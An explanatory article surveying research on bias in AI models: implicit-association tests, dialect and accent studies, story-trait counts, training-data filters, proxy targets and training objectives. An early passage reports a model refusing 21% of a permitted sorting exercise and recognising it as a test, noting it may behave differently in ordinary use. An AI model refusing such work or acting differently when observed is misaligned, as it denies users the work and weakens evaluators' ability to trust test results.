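Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure links between groups and ideas that people may not report. Participants press keys to sort words as fast as they can, and many are faster when, for example, men's names share a key with career words than with family words. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026) adapts the test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee and Lai told a model to put men with career and women with family, then gave it a name to classify. In other runs they reversed the rule.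 Instead of measuring reaction time, they counted the tokens the model wrote before answering.

OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more tokens when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight tests. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused 21% of the requests, and in its reasoning it often identified the exercise as an implicit association test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

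One of the ten tests used flowers and insects, and all five models wrote more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words. The extra tokens therefore measure how unfamiliar a pairing is, and a pairing can be unfamiliar without any prejudice. They also didn't disadvantage anyone, because the models were only following a sorting rule.

A different association test looks at the answers themselves. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of career and family words and asked them to write either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is

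share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

The score is 1 for a completely stereotyped answer, 0 for a balanced one and −1 for a completely reversed one. Across 15 stereotypes, the average score was 0.488 without reasoning and 0.299 with it.

The models behind that average differed widely. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181 when the researchers switched its reasoning on, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only fell from 0.519 to 0.491, and Llama 3.3 did not change. The OpenAI scores, 0.413 and 0.130, came from two separate models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction from reasoning in ten models. A bias score should therefore be reported with the reasoning setting, and a reduction in one model is no reason to expect one in another.

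### Dialect and accent

The way people write can reveal their background even when they don't mention it. In the 1960s, sociolinguists developed the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of one speaker using different accents. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to language models, using text in African American English and Standard American English. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted writers of African American English 69% of the time and writers of Standard American English 62% of the time. Yet the same models could sound positive about Black people when asked about them explicitly.

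Comparing only two dialects can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to a dialect's low status. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added two more, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. If a model marked down only Nigerian Pidgin, prestige would be the likelier cause, but if it marked down both, the likelier cause would be the writer's apparent race or nationality. The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meanings and had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. From more than half a million scored judgements, they concluded that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

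Orji says that because the meanings match, any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", which is a little too strong. Dialect spellings are also rarer in training text, and a model may respond less favorably to any unusual spelling. Adding the same sentences with random typing errors would help separate the effect of dialect from that of unusual spelling.

With spoken input, the result of a bias test depends heavily on the task. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one of the Voxtral speech models answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whether the voice was American, British or Indian, male or female. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5.25 percentage points, so the order often mattered more than the accent.

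On a set of 24 speakers, *VIBE* (2026) found that models' answers varied more with the speaker's accent when the models gave advice (an average of 8.25) than when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The ranking of models by accent bias was similar on a second set of recordings.

Whether a test finds a gap can depend on how the advice is graded. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), graders gave 2,880 ratings of helpfulness to individual answers on a five-point scale. Most answers got a three, and accent had no significant effect across the models. But when graders compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, the advice given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the comparisons and lost to the advice given to speakers with every other accent. The models showed little difference in respectfulness, where 88% of the comparisons were ties.

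### Counting traits in stories

A model that keeps making its Jewish characters bankers has a stereotype, though one such story alone isn't evidence of bias. Le Jeune and colleagues built StereoTales to find such patterns without deciding in advance which to look for. Each prompt fixes one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model fills in everything else. Combining 79 traits with 36 situations gives 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 from 23 models in ten languages. Three other language models then read every story and recorded the character's profile.

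The measure is lift:

lift(a, b) = share of characters with trait b among those given trait a ÷ share with trait b among all characters

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the UK to rate them, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

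All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model put non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries, and 12 put Jewish characters in finance. Larger and more capable models did no better. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. Majority groups did not always fare better. Stories in the seven languages where Christianity is the majority religion contained more harmful associations about Christians than stories in the other three. The authors suggest that in English, for instance, the label "Christian" brought up stereotypes of working-class Latin American immigrants.

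The totals depend on the raters, who were 90% white and may not recognise an insult that is obvious in Hindi or Arabic. Lift also compares a model only with itself, so it cannot show amplification without a reference distribution. It flags the link between old age and retirement as readily as the one between Jewish people and money. Because every prompt specifies a trait, testers can learn little about erasure from this method. To measure erasure, they have to leave the group unspecified and count who appears, as researchers have done for caste and religion in stories.

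### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

A BBQ question names two groups, hints at a stereotype and has a correct answer. Developers can train a model on such questions, and have good reason to, because an openly prejudiced answer is embarrassing. Writing stories, giving advice and responding to unclear emergency calls have no correct answer to train towards. Each output from these tasks may be acceptable by itself, and the bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of them.

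Apsel and Jones provide some evidence that models have learned to handle recognisable stereotypes in particular. They repeated their test with words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. If reasoning suppressed learned associations in general, it should have weakened these too, but it did not do so in any model. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out values that developers taught the model, though they could not observe the process inside these systems.

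Models also seem worst at recognizing the stereotypes they produce most, so asking a model to check its own writing for bias works least well for those stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the same associations that the human panel had rated, and the two sets of ratings agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about education, employment and income, which were among the most common in their stories, and slightly overrated the harm of those about gender.

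### What can be said against indirect tests

Psychologists still dispute what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. Some think it detects hidden attitudes. Others think it detects which words and groups occur together in a person's surroundings, whatever that person believes, and Apsel and Jones describe this view as gaining ground. A language model learns from such co-occurrences, so a high score may show only that it has learned how people write. A model that has learned that novels contain more male than female engineers won't necessarily reject a female engineer.

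The test format can also create a preference. If a model has to write "Ben" or "Julia" beside the word "salary", a very slight tendency toward one name can lead it to choose that name consistently. In a real conversation, it could use neither. Apsel and Jones warn that a lower score may mean less bias or only better performance on this test.

The best reply would be evidence that the scores predict decisions. Jia and colleagues report that stronger associations did predict discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This makes the scores harder to dismiss, but the study used prompts to measure both the associations and the choices, and it involved no real patients. It is still unknown whether a model's association score predicts what happens to real patients or applicants.

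These objections are strongest against indirect tests that use word lists and token counts, where the output affects nobody. They are much weaker against the dispatch calls and care summaries, because a dispatcher or social worker would act on the priority level or summary itself. An association score is a good reason to run a swap test on the real task, but it is weak evidence that a product is discriminatory.

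### Matching the test to the harm

| Possible harm | Test to run | What to compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse decisions about members of a group | Real cases with only the group changed, including unclear cases | Size and direction of the change in the decision | Proxies that nobody swapped |
| Worse help for people with a certain dialect or accent | The same request in several dialects or voices | Answers head to head, for usefulness as well as politeness | Whether the model reacts to the group or to unusual text or sound |
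| Guesses based on stereotypes when facts are missing | BBQ, with both ambiguous and complete questions | Accuracy, and which way the wrong answers lean | Bias in tasks that offer no "not enough information" option |
| Stereotyped portrayals | Many stories about each group, in every language the product supports | How often each trait appears with each group | Whether the pattern exceeds the one in the training data |
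| Erasure | Many stories from prompts that name no group | Who appears, against a stated reference distribution | Groups for which the tester has no label |
| Stereotyped associations that may affect later decisions | Sentence pairs or word association | The same model before and after a change in training | Whether anyone is worse off |

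## Tracing bias to the data

Developers can find out whether a gap comes from the data or from the training method by changing one at a time. They keep the method and train on different data, then return to the original data and train with a different method. Each time, they measure the same gap on the same test set. Suppose a hiring model recommends men more often than women, and four versions of it give these gaps:

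| | Usual method | Changed method |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 30 points | 24 points |
| Corrected records | 12 points | 10 points |

With the usual method, correcting the records narrows the gap by 18 points. With the original records, changing the method narrows it by only 6, so most of the gap came from the records. The version with both changes shows whether the two effects depend on each other. With a small group they often do, because a model can fail on it both because there are few examples and because each one counts for little in the average loss. Either adding examples or giving the existing ones more weight might then close nearly the whole gap, in which case there is no single answer to how much of it the data caused.

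Training results also depend on chance, because a random number called the seed sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Each version therefore needs several runs with different seeds. The new data should be about the same size as the old, or the test can't separate the effect of better examples from that of more examples.

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, the next-word training on a huge body of text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) instead swapped the data used in finetuning, the cheaper stage that follows. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own set of example requests and answers and, separately, on the other model's. They then scored every version on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and stereotyping. Versions with the same pretrained model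 resembled each other more than versions with the same tuning data. On a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (perfectly separate groups), grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data 0.028, so even the stronger pattern was weak. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The result points to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 differ in design and training objective as well as in text, so it does not show that the text is responsible.

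### Groups that are missing or rare

Developers who can't retrain a model can still inspect its data, starting with how many examples come from each group. A low count does not prove that scarcity caused the errors. Suppose a speech recogniser learned from 100,000 recordings in one accent and 2,000 in another, and gets 5% of words wrong in the common accent and 20% in the rare one. If the developers can train a second recogniser, they can test whether scarcity explains the gap by using only 2,000 recordings of the common accent. If it also gets about 20% of words wrong, scarcity is enough to explain the gap. If it gets 8% wrong, the rare accent's recordings probably have another problem, such as careless transcripts.

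With web text, it is hard even to count how much comes from each group. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents that Google researchers had selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In a sample, 51.3% of the pages were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures overstate the imbalance by an unknown amount, because many sites use servers abroad.

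Developers also sort web pages with language-identification programs, which are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives this as one reason why data pipelines lose such text. C4's makers kept a page only if the program gave at least a 99% probability that it was English, a strict rule for a page that mixes English with another language. Pipelines can also keep text they should discard. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Isaac Caswell, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had volunteers read samples from 205 single-language collections. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, so a developer who trusted the labels would have wrongly counted those languages as present.

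African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, shows why the quality of training text matters as well as the quantity. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier on 12 collections of training text. It identified this variety in 0.18% of documents in the collection with the most, 0.007% in RedPajama, and 0.0009% in a collection restricted to educational pages. Three native speakers then read 1,054 of the documents it had picked out from C4, another of the collections. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in 23% of those the classifier was most certain about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares could therefore be even lower, although the classifier may also have missed some examples.

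The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain the dialect's features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these did not seem to be written by humans, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more than would be expected by chance. Using the same classifier to collect more web pages would give a model more examples of the dialect, but many of them would be caricatures.

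### What the filters removed

A group can be well represented on the web and still be rare in the training data, because developers discard most of what they collect. The developers of C4 dropped every page that contained any of several hundred "bad" words, including "sex", from a list originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. At the rate for African American English, a dialect that made up 1% of the pages before filtering would make up about 0.6% afterwards.

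Much of the removed text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity, and some of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage. The 42% figure needs some caution because it relies on a dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues later found unreliable on C4. Part of it may reflect song lyrics with swear words rather than everyday writing.

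C4's word list is old, but newer filters have similar effects. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language.

Many quality filters are classifiers trained to score text by its similarity to a reference collection that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, as *AboutMe (2024)* explains. Good writing that differs from the collection can therefore get a low score. *Who's in and who's out? (2024)* cites a finding that the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured text from larger schools and from schools in wealthier and urban areas. But using Wikipedia as the reference does not always disadvantage a dialect. In the comparison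 by Deas and colleagues, three filters did not favour white Americans' English, and two of them used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

Different filters can also disadvantage different groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked up the people named in Common Crawl pages and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Three of the filters gave these results:

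| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed women's names almost twice as often as men's. The quality filters removed men's names more often, and because they also removed far more text, a developer who checked only the word list would get the direction of the overall effect wrong. The count covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it is weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary people.

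*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also examines mentions of transgender people. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the sexual word list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. These rates show which filters flagged each group's sentences, but not how much of all writing about transgender people was removed. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure overstates how often filters err in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

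Filtering multilingual data by quality adds another risk. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection (2026)* describes classifiers that use machine translation to carry English quality ratings over to other languages. These classifiers matched ones built specifically for each language, but their scores shifted for languages outside the training set. If every language had the same cut-off, a downward shift would discard good text because of its language. Setting a separate cut-off for each language would avoid this.

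Developers can check a filter by keeping what it removes, comparing removal rates across groups, and asking members of the affected groups to read a sample. Outsiders usually can't, because they lack the details. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters in general terms and seldom come with the code. Switching a filter off can also let in unwanted text. C4's word list, for example, removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped. These checks show only what the filter removed. To learn whether it made the model worse for a group, developers have to train one version with the filter and one without it.

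### A record that stands in for what was wanted

A dataset can include everyone and still measure the wrong thing. US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The score's makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Cost was a proxy target here, a recorded outcome that a model learns to predict in place of the outcome its makers care about.

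The researchers used the medical records and insurance claims of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital to compare patients who had the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses could be too low for people who see doctors less often, but laboratory results showed the same pattern, with more severe diabetes and high blood pressure among the Black patients.

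The score did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The bias arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty, distance and distrust keep people from getting care. Even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked them too low. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

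They then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Optum, which made the score, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and Optum then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, and told it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate.

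A proxy target is a problem of both data and objective. The cost data reflected unequal access to care, but the records also contained diagnoses and laboratory results, and the developers chose cost as y, the value that the average loss formula compares with the model's predictions. As long as y remained cost, neither collecting data on more patients nor changing the formula would have helped. The four-version test can therefore miss a proxy target altogether. Developers need to train a further version that changes only the target, and judge every version against the outcome they actually want.

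### How stereotypes in text reach a model

A language model is trained to predict the next word, so it can learn any association between words in its training text. Dodge and colleagues looked for one such association in C4. A question-answering model trained on C4 tended to associate Jewish people with good traits and Arab people with bad ones. Among the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" in C4, 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The difference was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles. The match between the model's answers and C4 suggests that the model learned its bias from the text, but the researchers did not test this by training a second model on different text.

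The most detailed study of how such associations develop is *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* by Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. At each one, they used StereoSet and a revised CrowS-Pairs to measure how often the model gave the stereotyped sentence of a pair the higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable values, the score rose most within the first 6.82% of pretraining and then largely levelled off. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% to 58% in the first 20,000 steps, about 1% of the full training length. The model's general ability to predict words improved over the same period.

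The starting score of 46% also shows why 50% is a poor definition of neutral. An untrained model has no information about any group, so its choices reflect only the form of the sentences, such as their length. On pairs about religion, the model scored 21% before training and 41% after 20,000 steps. A tester who saw only the second score might conclude that the model leaned against religious stereotypes, although training had moved it 20 points towards them.

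To see whether the scores followed the training text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each pair occurred within 40 words of each other. Their measure for a group word u and a trait word v was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log<sub>2</sub> [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

The value is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together twice as often. One of the pairs describes Italy as full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. If "Italy" occurred near "lazy" twice as often as chance predicts, and near "diligent" as often as chance predicts, the difference would be 1 in favour of the stereotype. The researchers then tested whether pairs with a larger difference in the text also got a more stereotyped response from the model, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency. There was no such relationship at the start of training,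 but by step 2,000 it was statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, an older open model, and it remained so.

### What changing the recipe did

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that had the same design and length of training but different text. All 25 rated the stereotype as more likely in over half the cases on both tests, scoring 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet.

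Particular changes to the data had uneven effects. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Mixing two collections did not always produce a score between those of the originals. On StereoSet, a model trained only on the Dolma collection scored 61.0% and one trained only on DCLM scored 61.9%, but a model trained on a quarter Dolma and three-quarters DCLM scored 63.5%.

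Some of this unevenness is probably chance, because the researchers tested only one seed for each recipe. They measured the effect of the seed in ten smaller Pythia models trained on identical text. Those models' StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, compared with 1.14 across the 25 recipes. If the larger models vary as much from seed to seed, chance would account for about half of the variance between recipes. Two runs of one recipe could then easily differ by 1.6 points, which is the gap between the mixture and DCLM alone. The 95% confidence intervals of these scores also overlap. On CrowS-Pairs, the mixture scored between its two ingredients.

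The seed had its largest effect on stereotypes about physical appearance, where the ten CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 46% to 65%. That category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. A developer could still conclude that a new dataset had removed or doubled the bias, when the change came only from the seed.

### Whether later training removes the associations

Most developers try to remove bias after pretraining, when they tune the model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2's overall stereotype scores hardly changed during these stages. They also measured how strongly models from three families preferred stereotyped sentences before and after tuning. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it shrank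 slightly in all three.

They then added random noise to the word that names the group, which disrupted the preference, and restored the model's internal values one place at a time to see where the preference came back. The same places mattered before and after tuning. Values copied from either the tuned or the untuned model into the other restored the preference about as well as the receiving model's own values, so tuning had left the learned associations largely in place.

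Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective repair must happen during pretraining, but their evidence does not establish this. They used sentence-pair tests, which have well-known faults and measure which sentence a model rates as more probable, whereas tuning mainly changes how a model answers requests. A tuned model might avoid stereotypes in conversation and still give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. They also tried BBQ, which requires answers, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters regardless of the question. The models tested had at most 13 billion adjustable values, far fewer than the largest models have, so the results may not apply to those.

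### "Just fix the data"

In June 2020, a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". *Fuck the Algorithm (2025)* recounts the dispute that followed between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, and objects that LeCun's view dismisses the algorithm as a possible cause.

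Yahia and colleagues' work supports LeCun in one respect, since the models' preferences followed the words that occur together in their training text. But this correlation doesn't show that changing the text would change the model, or by how much. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can yet predict which changes to a dataset would produce a desired behaviour, so developers proceed by trial and error. The 25 recipes illustrate this difficulty, but they aren't a fair test of what better data could do, because their makers designed them to study general ability, not to reduce bias.

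In 2023, Stella Biderman and other researchers ran a more direct experiment. They went back to late checkpoints of several Pythia models and repeated the last part of pretraining with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They changed nothing else, and the models' gender stereotype scores fell. The text can therefore cause the bias, and changing the text late in pretraining can still reduce it, even though the associations form early. The swap is not a usable repair, because a model trained on text that calls every man "she" learns false things about the world.

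## Tracing bias to a training loss averaged over everyone

Suppose 90% of people have a true value of 0 and 10% have a true value of 1. Every record is correct, the sample matches the population, and a model has to give the same number for everyone. That number depends on how the developers define error:

| What training minimises | Number given | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority | Average squared error |
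|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average absolute error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Squared error of the worse-off group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Minimising squared error gives the mean, and minimising absolute error gives the median. The median here is 0, which takes no account of the minority's value, because moving the prediction towards 1 increases the error for nine people for every one whose error it reduces. Minimising the worse group's error treats the groups equally, but the average squared error is then nearly three times the lowest possible. Every row uses the same data, so the differences come only from the objective.

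The value 0.1 is exactly right as a forecast of the share of people who will need a service, but as a setting applied to each person, it suits the majority and is badly wrong for the minority. Minimizing cross-entropy would also give 0.1, just as it gave "his" a probability of 0.9 in the engineer sentence. A model that accurately reproduces the frequencies in its data can thus leave the minority with 81 times the majority's squared error.

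### When the model can tell the groups apart

If the model also receives an input that identifies each person's group, it can predict 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. All three objectives then lead to the same predictions, with no error for anyone.

Most real models have only an imperfect clue to which group a person belongs to. Suppose 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority share the clue. Since the majority is nine times as large, half the people with the clue belong to each group. A model that minimises average squared error therefore predicts 0.5 for all of them and about 0.01 for everyone else. The minority's squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.32, while the majority's rises from 0.01 to 0.025. The minority's error is still about 13 times the majority's, even though the clue is equally accurate for both groups.

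Even a perfect clue helps only once the model has learned to use it. Suppose the model has one adjustable setting for each group, and both start equally far from the right value. If each training step changes a setting by a tenth of the slope of the average loss, the majority's error shrinks by 18% per step and the minority's by 2%. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size then takes 24 steps for the majority and 228 for the minority. Many training programs rescale the steps for each setting, which would remove most of this delay. But in a real network the two groups share most of the settings, so rescaling can't separate them as cleanly.

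### Why training learns the majority first

Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, give a general theory of this delay. It begins by splitting the average loss into two parts:

L(θ) = L<sub>maj</sub>(θ) + L<sub>min</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's settings. Each part adds up one group's losses and divides by the total number of examples. The theory compares the model that minimises L with a "stereotypical" one that minimises only L<sub>maj</sub>, ignoring the minority. Under the theory's assumptions, the two models are close together.

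A model with a single setting shows why. Near its lowest point, each part of the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. Call the steepness of the majority's bowl a and that of the minority's bowl b. The whole loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel, which gives

distance from the stereotypical solution = b/(a + b) × distance between the two groups' own best settings

The ratio b/a therefore determines how far the minority can move the model away from the stereotype. In a linear model, a group's steepness is its share of the examples multiplied by the average square of the input that the setting acts on. With shares of 90% and 10% and equal inputs, b/(a + b) is 0.1, the answer in the opening example. If the input's variance is also only a tenth as large within the minority, the figure falls to about 0.011, so the trained model moves only about 1% of the way towards what the minority needs.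 For this reason, Bachoc and colleagues assume an imbalance in variance as well as in population.

The same ratio explains why the model learns the majority first. Each training step follows the combined slope of the two parts, and the majority's slope is larger almost everywhere. In the opening example, where the model must give everyone the same number, the minority's slope is larger only when that number is between −0.125 and 0.1. From any other starting point, the model at first moves much as if it were learning from the majority alone. The minority substantially affects training only once the model has nearly fitted the majority, and Bachoc and colleagues derive a lower bound on the additional training this requires.

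Deep-learning experiments on tabular data and images illustrate the theory. A developer who stops training when the average looks good may stop long before the model has learned the minority. Training longer may not fix this, because a model can memorise the minority examples it has seen and still fail the next person from that group.

### Large models and misleading cues

A misleading cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in most training examples but does not determine it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a program that learns to recognise blond hair can do well by looking for signs of gender. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a type of regression, that relying on such a cue can lower the error on new data that resemble the training data. Minimising the average error over everyone may therefore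 lead a program to use the cue, and its results on an ordinary test set may be better for it.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models that classified hair colour in CelebA. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training photographs. Models trained on the plain average loss had a high worst-group error at every size. They then gave each combination of gender and hair colour the same total weight in training. With this weighting, the smallest model had a worst-group error of 25.6%, but the largest ones misclassified more than 60% of the worst group, even though their average error was lower and they made no mistakes on the training photographs.

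Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how many examples a model must memorise under each strategy. Suppose 2,700 of 3,000 training examples fit the cue and 300 contradict it, while the genuine evidence is noisy and misleading in 20% of cases. A model that uses the cue has to memorise 300 examples, and one that uses the evidence has to memorise 600. A large enough model can reach a training loss of zero either way, but the usual training methods tend towards the solution that needs less memorising, which here is the cue. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so when training gives them extra weight, it has to use the evidence that works for everyone.

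In a simulation of 3,000 examples with a 90/10 split, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, large models did best. They also proved a result for a more extreme case, with about 2,000 majority examples for every minority one and a very reliable cue. In that case, a sufficiently large linear model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small one with the extra weighting can get less than a quarter wrong.

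Design choices other than size also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that, on synthetic images combining a genuine feature with a misleading one, models trained with a higher learning rate, meaning larger steps, tended to rely less on the misleading one. The data stayed the same, so the change came from the training method.

### Hooker's argument and the case of compression

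Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its data. She argues that developers choose among designs with similar average accuracy, some of which do more harm than others. These choices include how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. This limit can erase a pattern that appears in only a few records, while making little difference to one that a million people share. She also argues that changing a design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data.

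Compression is the best-studied example. To reduce the computation a model needs, developers prune it (delete some of its internal values) or quantise it (store those values less precisely). They usually check that average accuracy has barely changed. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same after pruning because the deleted values mattered mainly for unusual cases.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), an earlier study by Hooker and others, pruned 95% of the values in a model that classified hair colour in photographs. Accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate for men rose by 49.54% in relative terms, from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The rate for women rose by only 6%, but from a higher start of 4.12%, so the gap between men and women narrowed slightly in percentage points. A claim that compression "amplifies bias" should therefore specify whether it compares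 relative increases or percentage-point gaps.

In speech recognition, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, retrained the part that connects it to a language model, and measured the share of words it got wrong:

| Layers removed (of 32) | Everyone | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap between the two |
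|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 points |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 points |

A developer who looked only at average error would remove two layers and consider the system improved, even though the group with the most errors had become worse off. Selecting a model by average error therefore has the same weakness as training on average error. The first cut raised overall error by 10.8 points in the smallest version of the system and by 2.3 points in the medium-sized version, so a developer would have noticed the damage in those cases.

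The result is less conclusive than the widening gap suggests. Black speakers had about twice the error rate of Asian speakers both before pruning and after pruning eight layers, so both groups' error rates grew roughly in proportion. Kolluri and colleagues also trained each version with only one random seed. Their significance test covers chance in the choice of recordings but not in training. Chance in training could account for a change as small as 0.9 points. On a second set of recordings, in English, Danish and Dutch, gaps between accents persisted but did not clearly widen.

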